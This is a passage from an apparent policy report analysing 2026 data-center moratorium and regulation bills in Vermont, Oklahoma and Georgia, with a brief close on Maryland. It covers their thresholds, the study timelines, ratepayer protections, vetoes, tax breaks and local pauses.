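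The council wanted time to write rules on zoning, siting and construction, which was not the purpose of HB 120. Lapp, who had been neutral in February, told Inside Climate News that local moratoriums were useful because state and federal regulators had not finished their rules to protect households. Senator Katie Fry Hester, who led the legislature's work on data centers, said that counties needed time to update their own rules and that the state registry would not start until January 2027. Other counties chose shorter pauses. Washington County (2026) and Worcester County (2026) each adopted a 12-month pause, while The Banner reported six-month pauses in Montgomery and Frederick counties. It also reported that a Montgomery council committee backed 18 months as a compromise between proposals for six months and two years.

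Calvert, Fisher's county, has a six-month pause on new applications. All five commissioners voted for it after Amazon withdrew a plan for three data centers near Calvert Cliffs, according to FOX 5 DC's *Calvert County Commissioners unanimously pass 6-month data center moratorium*. One commissioner put the project's budget at $22 billion and the county's potential revenue at $400 million a year. HB 120's sponsors had in mind sites like this one, beside a nuclear plant, provided they added enough generation. But more than 10,000 people signed a petition for a moratorium, and residents at the hearing raised concerns about the power grid and also about water and noise, which co-location would not have addressed.

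## Vermont: a pause on large AI data centers, and the regulation bill that replaced it

Senator Becca White, a Democrat from Windsor County, and four colleagues sponsored Vermont's Senate Bill 205 (S.205), which would have banned the largest AI data centers until July 1, 2030. Unlike the sponsors of Maryland's bill, they wanted time for a study, in which the state's Public Utility Commission would work out how to regulate the centers. The bill never left its first committee. Legislators instead passed a House bill, H.727, which would have let large data centers go ahead under strict conditions, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it.

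### A long pause for a short study

The text of S.205, published by the Vermont General Assembly, would have barred anyone from operating an AI data center, starting to build one or preparing a site for one before July 2030. The ban covered only facilities that needed more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to" training AI models, running them, or related simulation and data generation. A 150 MW campus with 90 MW of AI computing and 60 MW of ordinary cloud storage would not have been covered. The bill also did not define "facility", so a developer could have argued that two neighboring 90 MW buildings were separate facilities.

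The commission's report was due on January 15, 2027. It had to cover water, noise, farmland, jobs and grid reliability, among other subjects, and consider a way of dividing costs that would not leave other electricity customers worse off.

That left almost three and a half years between the report and the end of the pause. Legislators would have needed some of that time to pass a law, and the commission more to write rules under it, but the sponsors did not tie the end date to either step. The pause would have ended in 2030 even if legislators had ignored the report, and if the state had finished its rules in July 2028, it would have continued for two more years unless legislators repealed it.

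In a story published by New England Public Media, White said that AI and its infrastructure were spreading at a frightening pace and that "we need to slow it down." Senator Bernie Sanders was urging the same nationally. At the first hearing, White called the bill a "common sense pause" that would spare Vermont a patchwork of local responses, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate Finance reviews bill to pause large AI data-center builds* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting. White also warned of higher costs for other customers and said a single large AI center could use up to 5 million gallons of fresh water a day. That is an extreme case, and a typical data center uses 300,000 gallons a day, according to *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* by Representative Kathleen James, who chairs the House energy committee.

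The Senate Finance Committee discussed S.205 on January 15 and on three days in February. The Vermont General Assembly's record lists five witnesses: White; the lawyer who drafted the bill; two analysts from the National Conference of State Legislatures; and a liaison from the Public Utility Commission. It lists no witness from a utility, developer or environmental group, and it records no vote.

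### A ninth of the state's peak demand

No developer had proposed a data center big enough for S.205 to stop. In February, VELCO, the company that runs the state's high-voltage lines, told a House committee that nobody was asking to connect a large data center to those lines (Sciarrotta and Louiselle, 2026, *H.727, An act relating to sustainable data center deployment*). Vermont's existing data centers are small. *Vermont plugs into the data center conversation* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that at least three in Chittenden County use about 5 MW in total.

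The first known attempt to build a large data center in Vermont was in St. Albans in 2025. The developer considered an 8 to 12 MW version and a 50 MW version. The former town manager told Gaffney that the larger one would have brought about 1,000 temporary construction jobs and 20 permanent ones. The project collapsed because connecting it to the grid would have cost around $30 million. The 50 MW version was half the minimum size that S.205 covered.

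A 100 MW data center would still be very large for Vermont, where demand peaks at about 900 MW. At full power, it would use the equivalent of a ninth of that peak. Edgerly Walsh (2026) estimated in *H.727*, testimony for the Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG), that such a center would use 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 13 percent of all the electricity sold in the state, if it ran at 80 percent of capacity on average. Nationally, data centers are estimated to use closer to 50 percent than 80 percent of the capacity they request. At 50 percent, the center's share would be about 8 percent.

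Experts disagreed about whether a developer would want to build a large data center in Vermont. In the New England Public Media story, Sam Chevalier, who studies power systems at the University of Vermont, said that expensive electricity and limited infrastructure made it "kind of a non-starter." Sciarrotta told lawmakers that data centers earn so much that electricity rates are not their main worry. The St. Albans case supports Chevalier's point about infrastructure, but only for mid-sized projects, because a company spending billions of dollars on a data center could afford a $30 million connection.

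Green Mountain Power, the state's largest utility, said a data center of the right size in the right place could lower other customers' bills, as happens when existing plants and lines have room for a new user. It studied five sites, including land beside the former Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, and found they could take 50 to 200 MW without serious problems for the grid. Some of the projects it considered workable were therefore large enough for S.205 to ban.

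### Regulation instead of a ban

Representative Laura Sibilia, an independent from Dover, introduced H.727 on January 21. The bill covered any data center able to use 20 MW or more, whether or not the center ran AI, so it would have applied to the larger St. Albans proposal. It also counted buildings on adjoining land as one facility if they had the same owner, which made it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a project.

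Sibilia, in *Vermont's Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting*, described the bill as "neither a moratorium on data centers nor an open invitation for unchecked development." A developer who met its conditions could build at any time. Sibilia wanted the rules in place before a company had made commitments, and argued that they would also help developers, who would know in advance how Vermont would judge a project. This persuaded the utility Green Mountain Power. *H.727* (Morgan, 2026), its April presentation to a Senate committee, supported the version the House had passed as a framework "as opposed to a moratorium."

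The bill's central requirement was a contract between the data center and its utility, which the Public Utility Commission had to approve. The final text, the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026), required the contract to last at least 10 years and include a minimum payment and collateral, much like a large-load tariff. The commission also had to find that the contract would benefit the state's economy and not harm the grid. Sibilia had proposed a separate customer class with its own tariff, but the governor's administration suggested the contract instead, in Poor's (2026) edits for the Department of Public Service.

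Every large data center would also have needed a permit under Act 250, Vermont's land use law, even in areas where other development is exempt. District commissions would have reviewed each data center's noise and its effects on water, farmland, wildlife and local services.

Both chambers supported regulation but passed different versions of the bill. The differences became important when Scott said any new bill should start from something closer to the House version.

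| Subject | House version, March | Final version, May |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to other customers | Contract must "mitigate the risk" that they pay "unwarranted costs" | Contract must ensure they are "insulated from all costs" |
| Length of contract | No minimum | At least 10 years |
| Power on site | Early consultation on energy efficiency | As much renewable generation as technically feasible; fuel-burning backup generators only in emergencies |
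| Annual payment for local energy projects | None | 60 percent of the center's yearly electricity use, multiplied by a rate set in state law |
| Water quality | Ordinary permits, plus a state certificate based on federal Clean Water Act criteria | Ordinary permits, plus a special assessment for surface water use above 150,000 gallons a day |
| PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) | No adding PFAS to discharged water | Discharges must meet state standards or, where none exist, cooling water may contain no more PFAS than the water taken in |

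By Edgerly Walsh's estimate, a 20 MW center uses 140 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent in the state's rate would have added $840,000 to its annual payment. The final version also required data centers to join or set up a "virtual power plant," a network of batteries and adjustable equipment that can supply power or cut demand when the grid is strained. Jigar Shah, a former head of the US Energy Department's loan program, testified that such requirements were the right tools for Vermont, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation's Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026).

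Some critics blamed the Senate's changes for the bill's failure. Despathy (2026), in *Extortion and pollution killed the data center bill*, objected to a late fee and to what the commentary called a water pollution loophole. Smith (2026), in *Vermonters deserve honesty about the failure of the data center bill*, also argued that a Senate addition had spoiled a strong bill. Edgerly Walsh replied that the final version protected Vermonters better "in almost every way." That is right about electricity costs and air pollution, but the critics have a point about water. The Senate dropped the certificate and replaced the ban on adding PFAS with limits. It also added a presumption that a data center with a surface water permit issued after the special assessment would not cause undue pollution, so opponents would have to prove otherwise.

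### The veto and the failed override

The House passed its version by voice vote on March 31. The bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee, which still had S.205, but in April the full Senate moved the House bill to the Natural Resources and Energy Committee. Finance later endorsed that committee's version. The Senate approved it 26 to 3 on May 15 and gave it final passage on May 19. The House accepted the changes by voice vote on May 20, according to FastDemocracy's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026) and James.

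Governor Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.727 on May 28. In his letter, reprinted in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, he said Act 250, the Public Utility Commission, environmental permits and local zoning already gave the state enough power to prevent harm. He also warned that the bill would set a precedent and discourage other industries that use a lot of energy, such as semiconductor manufacturing. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, praised the veto and said the bill would have meant endless permitting and punitive fees.

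Scott's first argument has some support. The commission must already approve large customers' tariffs and contracts and ensure that those customers pay the costs they impose on the system, as Poor told the House committee. But Kerrick Johnson, who heads the Department of Public Service, said it would be "prudent" to strengthen the existing protections. H.727 would have turned much of what the commission could demand case by case into fixed requirements. It would also have imposed duties involving renewable power and local energy projects, which went well beyond protecting customers from costs.

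The argument about other industries is weaker. H.727 applied only to businesses that provide data processing and hosting, so it would not have covered a chip factory. Scott was concerned about the signal the bill would send, but he gave no example of a company that had reconsidered investing in Vermont because of it.

The House tried to override the veto on May 29, the last day of the session. The Vermont Legislature's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2026) shows 83 votes in favor, 52 against and 15 members absent. An override takes two-thirds of the members present, which was 90 of 135, so it failed by seven votes and the Senate did not have to vote. Even if all 15 absent members had attended and voted to override, the count would have been 98 of 150, two short of the 100 then needed.

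All 52 votes against were Republican. James wrote that Republicans had "flipped" after the veto, but nobody can check this member by member because the House had passed the bill on voice votes. One of the 52, Representative McCoy of Poultney, had moved on May 20 to suspend the rules so that the House could take up the Senate's changes at once, but this procedural step does not prove support for the bill. Some who sustained the veto said the final version was worse than the one they had passed in March, according to VPIRG's *The data center bill excuse you may be hearing*.

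### Towns act, and supporters plan for 2027

Both bills expired with the two-year session, along with the studies they would have ordered. Meanwhile, some towns made their own rules, producing the patchwork White had wanted to avoid. Voters in Royalton had already approved a five-year moratorium on AI and cryptocurrency data centers at their annual town meeting in March (Darr, 2026). South Burlington's planners instead proposed zoning that would treat facilities of up to 5,000 square feet as ordinary commercial buildings and allow those of up to 20,000 only in two industrial zones. McCallum (2026) reported in *Absent State Action, Vermont Towns Move to Block Data Centers* that more towns were moving to block data centers by September, even though most people agreed that enormous ones were unlikely to come.

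As in Maryland, neither a pause nor new state rules could have protected residents from the costs of data centers built elsewhere in the region. Johnson told lawmakers that those data centers could raise Vermonters' bills. Massachusetts and Connecticut both offer incentives to attract data centers.

Supporters of H.727 intend to try again in the session that begins in January 2027. "We'll be back next session," Edgerly Walsh wrote for VPIRG. In September, Vermont Conservation Voters began a petition and yard-sign campaign called "Don't Data Center Vermont" (Waterbury Roundabout, *Vermont Conservation Voters launches 'Don't Data Center Vermont' campaign*, 2026). Scott still said that month that Vermont needed no new state rules. But his natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, had just testified to Congress in favor of a bill directing states to limit what consumers pay for data centers'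 water (Robinson, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*, 2026). Moore supported making data center owners help pay for the water infrastructure they need.

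## Oklahoma: a Republican senator's pause until November 2029

Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1488 would have banned new data centers of 100 MW or more until November 1, 2029. Senator Kendal Sacchieri, a Republican from Blanchard, wrote the bill, but it had more in common with the Vermont Democrats' pause than with the one Maryland's Republicans proposed. Sacchieri wanted time for a study, and developers could not have ended the ban early by supplying their own power. The bill never got a hearing. The Republican legislature instead passed House Bill 2992, which allows large data centers but aims to keep other customers from paying for the equipment that serves those data centers.

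### A ban with a study attached

The bill defined a data center as a facility designed for a load of at least 100 MW and used mainly to store, manage and process digital data, according to BillTrack50. Unlike Vermont's bill, it covered ordinary cloud storage as well as AI. In March, developers were planning ten projects in Oklahoma totaling 1,700 MW, according to industry data cited in NonDoc's *Brad Boles, data center bill* (2026). They averaged 170 MW each, well above the bill's 100 MW threshold.

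SB 1488 would have banned "building or establishing" such a facility. Sacchieri told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that developers could still buy land in the meantime. The bill's effect on projects already under construction, such as one in Owasso that broke ground in October 2025, is less clear. Sacchieri described the bill as a pause on new data centers, but the official summary mentions no exemption for unfinished ones.

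During the pause, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, would have studied the effects of data centers on water, electricity rates and property values. The water study would have covered aquifers, streams, lakes and wastewater treatment plants, according to Cooper's *Senate Fiscal Summary*. The commission would also have had to identify the best locations for data centers and recommend rules to protect the grid, the environment and citizens' privacy.

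The commission expected to spend $300,000 to $400,000 on an outside consultant. That was the only cost in the fiscal summary, which did not estimate how much investment or tax revenue the state might lose during the pause.

The bill's weak point was that it only required the commission to finish its study before the pause ended. Oklahoma's legislature normally meets from February to May, so if the report had arrived in the fall of 2029, the pause would have expired before legislators could act on the findings in a regular session. Vermont's sponsors had made the opposite mistake by proposing a pause that ran for years after the study was due.

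### Sacchieri's reasons and the projects behind them

Sacchieri argued mainly that the state was making decisions it could not easily reverse. In the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*, she objected to letting developers build "anywhere and everywhere" without considering the long-term effects. She told The Frontier, a nonprofit news outlet, that legislators did not yet know enough to decide which regulations to write. In the Tulsa Flyer interview, she criticized tax breaks for data centers and asked for more openness about where the centers would get their water.

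The argument is more convincing for location than for electricity rates. Regulators can change rates after a data center opens, but they cannot move the building or restore the farmland under it.

Many residents had learned of projects late. Some technology companies had signed secrecy agreements with local officials. Sacchieri filed another bill, SB 1215, to restrict such agreements across state and local government. In October 2025, residents filled the council chambers in Coweta, near Tulsa, for an open house on a project by the developer Beale Infrastructure. In Sand Springs, opponents brought signs to a council meeting on February 3, the day after the legislature opened, but the council approved a zoning change for the project there by 6 to 1.

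Representative Amanda Clinton, a Tulsa Democrat, had already led an interim study of the industry, a set of hearings held between sessions, in October 2025. Public Radio Tulsa (2025) reported that the Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), one of the state's two largest utilities, had asked to raise household bills by more than $10 a month. The other, Oklahoma Gas & Electric (OG&E), expected to add about 60 cents a month in 2026 and more than $4 by 2031. The Corporation Commission's staff called demand from data centers and AI a major factor in the increases. The staff's assessment supports the concern about rates, but it does not mean that data centers caused the whole increase.

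Clinton was surprised to hear the state's commerce department estimate that a very large data center might create fewer than 10 permanent jobs per building, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma Studies Data Centers’ Water and Power Strain* (2025). But she also pointed to the large investments and to Tulsa companies growing by building or supplying data centers.

In OK Energy Today's *Legislator wants more questions and transparency of data center projects* (2025), Clinton said newer technology had eased some of her early alarm about water. She thought rivers and lakes could cope for now, but she advised communities to refuse any project that would pump groundwater. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers to make final changes to data center customer protection bill* (2026) reported that in an AARP survey of 850 Oklahomans, 88 percent were concerned about water availability and 86 percent about the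 reliability of their electricity.

### A bill that never got a hearing

The Senate sent SB 1488 to its Rules Committee on February 3 and directed that it go to Appropriations next, so the bill needed approval from both committees before the full Senate could vote. FastDemocracy's *SB 1488* (2026) records no vote in either committee.

By March 23, HB 2992 was the only data center bill still advancing, according to Southwest Ledger's *House gives big support to data center bill*. Representative Gann signed on to SB 1488 as its main House author on April 14, but by then the bill had missed the deadlines for leaving committee and passing the Senate. It died when the session ended in May. Because 2026 was the second and final session of that legislature, a pause would need a new bill in 2027.

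Sacchieri had expected wide public support, and the AARP survey suggests many people shared her concerns. But her bill conflicted with the position of her party's national leaders. Spotlight PA (2026) described Republican state legislators who wanted pauses as breaking with President Donald Trump and most Republicans in Congress. HB 2992 did not require a break with Trump; the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026) presented it as in line with his call for technology companies to pay for their own energy and infrastructure.

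### HB 2992: build, but pay for the equipment

Representative Brad Boles, a Republican from Marlow, wrote HB 2992 while running for a seat on the Corporation Commission. He first filed it as a shell bill, a placeholder without details. The House committee that handled energy bills, which Boles led, approved the full version 14 to 0.

Clinton's own bill, HB 3392, would have required the commission to study how large users affect the grid and household rates. It covered part of Sacchieri's study without a pause, and it had passed a committee 9 to 0. In March, Clinton backed HB 2992 instead. In all, 36 legislators from both parties became co-authors.

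The act covers new data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI facilities that add at least 75 MW of load, a lower threshold than SB 1488's. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) explains that buildings behind a single grid connection count together, so a developer cannot avoid the act by splitting such a site into smaller buildings.

Every electricity supplier, including cooperatives and city-owned utilities, would have to write a large-load tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature* (2026). The tariff would have to include credit requirements and terms for recovering unpaid costs if a customer leaves or cuts back. Contracts would generally have to last at least 10 years.

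As an example, Boles told the House that a data center using 80 percent of a new power plant should pay 80 percent of the plant's cost. Real cases will be harder, because the act requires regulators to charge customers according to the costs they cause, which leaves room for argument over the formula.

The act protects customers only from unjust rates that result "directly" from serving large users, so it may not cover increases in wholesale prices.

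KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026) reported that PSO had already filed a large-load tariff when Governor Kevin Stitt signed the bill on May 11, and that OG&E was about to file one. Both utilities welcomed the act. For their customers, it mostly put into law a policy the companies were already adopting. It probably changed more for cooperatives and city-owned utilities that had no such tariff.

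OG&E had also just agreed to supply three Google data centers in Muskogee and Stillwater. It is unclear whether the act covers them, because it applies to facilities that contract to add load "after July 1, 2026," which could refer to the date of the contract or the date the load arrives. OG&E said Google would pay the costs of connecting the three data centers to the grid.

Data centers that build their own power supply are exempt. A 2025 law, SB 480, made this easier by allowing companies to build off-grid plants for their own facilities. SB 1488 would have stopped these data centers too. The exemption matters little so far because developers plan to use local utilities for most of the projects announced in Oklahoma, according to *Some data centers are building their own power plants* (Bennett-Steele, 2026).

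The two chambers disagreed most visibly about notice to neighbors. The Senate's version would have required a public meeting and made developers notify the commission, the county and every property owner within five miles at least 60 days before buying land. The House rejected the Senate's changes, though Boles did not say which changes were the problem. The final act requires developers to notify only the commission, the county and owners of adjoining land, within 60 days after the purchase. It does not apply to land inside a municipality or an industrial park. Developers who fail to give notice face a fine of $1,500 a day.

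The House approved the final version 84 to 0 and the Senate 48 to 0 on May 5, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2992* (2026). The Senate has 48 members, so Sacchieri voted for it too. Senator Grant Green, the bill's Senate author, said it would prevent deals "behind closed doors without input from local property owners." His description fits the Senate's version better than the final law, which allows a developer to complete a purchase before telling anyone.

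### Amber learns of a project after the sale

Aligned Data Centers bought about 850 acres outside Amber, a town of about 400 people southwest of Oklahoma City, less than a month after the new notice rule took effect. The Frontier's *This rural Oklahoma town doesn’t want a data center* (2026) reports that the company paid $17 million for the site in late July and that town officials learned of the plan when the sale became public. Aligned met with residents on August 10, within the 60 days the act allows for formal notices.

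One opponent, Mark Straka, owns land about three miles east of the town. The Senate's five-mile rule would probably have entitled Straka to a notice before the sale. Neighbors at that distance get no notice under the final act.

The company plans up to 10 buildings and said it could break ground as early as December. It promised tax revenue for schools and hundreds of construction jobs, and said property values might rise. The commerce department estimated that 10 buildings would provide fewer than 100 permanent jobs. SB 1488 would have had the commission study the effect on property values, among other questions.

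Residents feared for their water because the area was already short of it. Aligned said it would truck in cooling water, which would spare the wells at the site but take the water from somewhere else. On August 6, Stitt had held a ceremony for HB 2992 and SB 259, a groundwater law. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026) described SB 259 as protection for groundwater as data centers expand.

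Amber had little power to stop the project. The site was outside the town limits, so Aligned did not need the town's zoning approval, and Grady County had no planning commission to regulate land there. Officials considered annexing the site. SB 1488 would have allowed the land purchase but, if the campus was designed for at least 100 MW, blocked construction until late 2029.

### The tax breaks survive

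Oklahoma tried to limit tax breaks for data centers before most other states did. The state offers manufacturers a five-year exemption from property tax and covers the cost. In 2021, Representative Kyle Hilbert wrote a law meant to keep new data centers out of that program, according to OK Energy Today's *Tax breaks for data centers are ending around the U.S* (2026). But The Frontier reported in early 2026 that data centers could still qualify. Hilbert, by then speaker of the House, said he wanted to make sure none could "slip through the cracks."

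His new bill, HB 4424, would have limited the exemption to data centers operating before January 1, 2027. To count as operating, a center would have needed working equipment, outside customers and revenue, and construction and testing would not have been enough, according to BillTrack50's *OK HB4424* (2026).

Sacchieri proposed a stricter bill, SB 1848. Some existing data centers had kept the exemption under an arrangement due to expire in 2036, and her bill would have ended that arrangement in 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Bill Summary*). The bill would also have barred data centers from incentives under the state's Local Development Act.

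Neither bill passed. The House sent HB 4424 to its Appropriations and Budget Committee on February 3, and the bill had stalled by late March, even though the speaker wrote it. Although Oklahoma had told large data centers to pay their own electricity costs, The Frontier reported in September that data centers still qualified for state breaks on property and sales taxes.

### Local pauses and the 2027 session

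Cities began to adopt their own pauses. Norman's council passed one in June (France, 2026, *Norman City Council enacts data center moratorium*). In November, Oklahoma City extended its pause through 2027 and the suburb of Edmond extended its pause through June 2027, according to KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026). Oklahoma City's council had just approved rezoning for a Beltline Energy project because the company had applied before the pause began.

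Tulsa was also likely to extend its pause through 2027. Tomlinson (2026) reported in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* that councilors expected to finish new zoning and planning rules for large data centers by March 31.

City pauses do not cover unincorporated land, such as the site at Amber, but counties can try to pause development there. In October, the commissioners of Bryan County, on the Texas border, passed a temporary pause on developing, permitting and building data centers, according to the Durant Democrat's *Commissioners approve moratorium on data centers* (2026).

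On September 29, nearly a dozen state legislators heard from developers, environmental agencies, local officials and residents about how to regulate the industry. The headline of Murphy (2026), *'Not enough data or expertise'*, suggests that the lack of information Sacchieri complained of in January was still a problem. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises energy companies, expected the industry to watch the 2027 session closely for another bill like SB 1488.

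## Georgia: two pause bills, one with a Republican co-sponsor

Georgia legislators filed two pause bills in January 2026. House Bill 1012 would have stopped local governments from issuing permits for new data centers until March 1, 2027. House Bill 1059 would have done the same from July 1, 2026, to the end of 2028. Both applied to data centers of any size, and neither left committee. Legislators gave much more attention to bills that would have protected electricity customers or ended a tax break for data centers, but those failed too. Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had promised a statewide pause, won the election for governor in November.

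### What the two bills would have done

Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat from Duluth, introduced HB 1012 on January 16. The bill calls data centers "a valuable economic resource" but says the state needs a pause to understand their effects on natural resources and the environment. It defines a data center as any facility, campus or group of linked facilities that houses working servers and cools, secures and connects data. Read literally, that definition would include a small server building at a hospital. The pause would have covered only permits from counties, cities and other local bodies, so state agencies could have kept issuing air and water permits.

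The bill was to take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026. Counties could therefore have kept approving data centers through June, and the actual pause would have lasted eight months. The early effective date would have done little except given developers notice to get permits sooner. The exemption covered individual permits rather than whole projects, so a developer who had a grading permit by June 30 but no building permit would still have had to wait for the building permit.

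Counties could have rewritten their zoning in eight months, but legislators would have struggled to pass statewide rules before the pause ended on March 1, 2027. That date falls seven weeks into the next legislative session, and in 2026 bills had until March 6 just to pass their first chamber.

Representative Derrick Jackson and four other Democrats introduced HB 1059 on January 28. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026) has the same definition and the same exemption for earlier permits, but its pause would have lasted 30 months. Its findings are also harsher, citing about 93 data centers operating or planned in Georgia and an "unprecedented and immediate strain" on electricity, water and local infrastructure. The sponsors made a more careful claim about household bills than the one in New York's bill, saying only that data centers' power demands "are correlated with" rising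 costs.

HB 1059 would also have created a 14-member commission to study the data center industry. The governor would have appointed three members from the power industry, one each from an investor-owned utility, an electric cooperative and Georgia Transmission. Legislative leaders would have chosen six members, and the chair of the utility commission two. The heads of the state agencies for economic development, community affairs and technology would have held the last three seats. The bill reserved no seat for a city, a county or a consumer advocate, although its sponsors wanted the commission to recommend either a statewide zoning ordinance or a model ordinance for local governments.

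The commission had three years for its study and had to report by October 1, 2029, nine months after the pause ended. Legislators would normally have taken up the findings in January 2030, when local governments could already have been issuing permits for a year. Oklahoma's sponsors had left open the possibility that their study would arrive too late to use, but under HB 1059 a late report was almost certain, because a three-year study that began in July 2026 would end in July 2029.

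### Who sponsored HB 1012, and why

Representative Jordan Ridley, a Republican from Woodstock, is the second of four sponsors named on HB 1012 as introduced. PRIA's *Local government; construction or development of new data centers*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists Ridley and four Democrats as sponsors. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* describes the bill as "Democratic-backed," which leaves out Ridley.

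Ridley's reasons are unclear. Georgia Recorder's *Outrage over surge of data centers in Georgia* (2026) does not quote Ridley, but it quotes Romman, who pointed to Ridley's signature as proof of bipartisan support. Ridley was the only Republican among the five sponsors, which is modest support in a legislature that Republicans controlled.

Romman told The Atlanta Voice that she wanted to give local and state officials time to write rules "before we permanently alter the landscape of our state." She said crowds were filling city halls to object to projects, and that land could not be restored once a data center covered it. She also wanted voters to have a chance in November to fill seats on the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. Romman and Derrick Jackson were both running for governor, and Romman said she had heard about the effects of data centers while campaigning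 around the state. She said the Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed HB 1012 before meeting with her about it.

The House sent HB 1012 to its Governmental Affairs Committee, according to LegiList's *HB 1012* (2026). The last action on it was a second reading on January 28, and BillTrack50's *GA HB1012* (2026) lists it as dead on April 2, when the session ended. HB 1059 also died in committee.

### New power plants and an angry electorate

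Romman had reason to care about the Public Service Commission because its five elected members set rates for Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, and decide whether it can build power plants. By the time the legislature met in January, the commission had approved nearly 10,000 MW of new capacity for the company, mostly to serve data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026) reports that the company planned to add about 13,000 MW in all, which would nearly double its generating fleet. Georgia Power expected to spend more than $52 billion on the expansion through 2030.

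Voters had already shown their anger about electricity prices in November 2025, when Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson unseated two Republican commissioners. Their victories cut the Republican majority to 3 to 2 on a commission that had been entirely Republican since 2006 (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which together added $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Those increases made voters doubt that the commission would shield them from further increases, although the plants approved for data centers cannot explain the earlier ones, because most were still years from opening.

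### Two attempts to protect electricity customers

A commission rule in place since early 2025 was meant to make new customers above 100 MW pay the costs of serving them. Senator Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome, told Georgia Recorder that the rule had enough loopholes "to drive a truck through" and lacked the permanence of a law. His Senate Bill 34 (SB 34), first filed in 2025, would have banned Georgia Power from charging households for any fuel, power plant or transmission costs tied to data centers. A commission spokesman replied that the bill mirrored the rule, which he said already protected customers very effectively.

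A flat ban like this depends on a sound method for deciding which equipment serves data centers. Amy Sharma, who runs the nonprofit Science for Georgia, cited a high-voltage line that crossed residential yards in Fayetteville. Residents had heard conflicting accounts of whether the line was for data centers or households. If a utility can describe such a line as general "grid strengthening," it can still charge all its customers for it.

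In February, a Senate committee replaced Hufstetler's text for SB 34 with language that Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition preferred, AJC reported. Hufstetler tried to restore the original on the Senate floor in March, but the chamber abruptly adjourned before it could vote on the bill.

The House had its own version, HB 1063, which set terms for contracts between utilities and data centers. The Center Square's *Georgia lawmakers greenlight data center bill* describes the bill's February committee hearing but gives its number as HB 1023. The bill went further than SB 34 in one respect, by protecting other customers if a data center ended its contract early. Georgia Power was neutral, and the Data Center Coalition supported the aim but wanted the bill to cover all large users and follow the commission's rule more closely. Both had strongly opposed Hufstetler's original bill, which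 suggests they expected HB 1063 to cost them much less.

Sharma told the committee that HB 1063 was a great start but would work only if Georgia Power's demand forecasts proved right for the next 45 years. Contract terms cannot help if the utility builds a power plant for a data center that never signs a contract. This gap was serious in Georgia because Georgia Power was adding plants based on its forecasts. The Georgia Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, made the same complaint about data centers "that may or may not show up," according to The Current's *Data center, PFAS bills didn’t pass but Georgia environmentalists saw some boosts* (2026).

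The House passed HB 1063, which Speaker Jon Burns called one of the country's strongest laws of its kind, but it died in the Senate. Georgia Power said customers were already protected. It had agreed to freeze base rates for three years, and it promised that revenue from data centers would put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household bill from 2029. AJC pointed out that "downward pressure" means bills will be lower than they would otherwise have been, but they could still rise.

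HB 528, a more modest bill by Democratic Representative Debbie Buckner, also failed. It would have required facilities with a peak demand of 30 MW or more to publish their energy and water use every year.

### The tax break that outlived four bills

Georgia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2018, and the exemption runs through 2031. State estimates put the revenue lost in fiscal year 2026 at about $2.5 billion, including local taxes, Inside Climate News reported. A state audit in December 2025 put the loss for the previous year at nearly $500 million, but that counted only the state's share. Local taxes explain part of the gap, but spending on equipment must also have grown quickly, or the later forecasters expected it to.

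The audit, by a University of Georgia institute, also found few permanent jobs and concluded that about 70 percent of the investment would have come without the exemption. On that estimate, Georgia gave up tax on all the equipment to attract about 30 percent of it. If the state ended the exemption and that 30 percent went elsewhere, it would recover about $1.75 billion a year rather than the full $2.5 billion.

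In 2024, legislators passed HB 1192, which would have frozen the exemption for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, vetoed the bill. Kemp wrote that companies had already made plans that relied on the exemption and that an "abrupt" freeze would undermine their investments, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*.

Two senators tried again in January 2026. SB 408, by Democrat Nan Orrock of Atlanta, would have ended the exemption for all data centers in 2027. SB 410, by Republican Matt Brass of Newnan, would have ended it for new data centers but let existing ones keep it until 2028 or 2031. The delay for existing centers addressed Kemp's main objection of 2024. SB 410 would also have set new rules for utilities' contracts with large customers, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026), a business group's summary of the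 session.

Brass had once supported the exemption. Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion campus on more than 800 acres down the road from his home, changed his mind. The local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue," Brass said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*.

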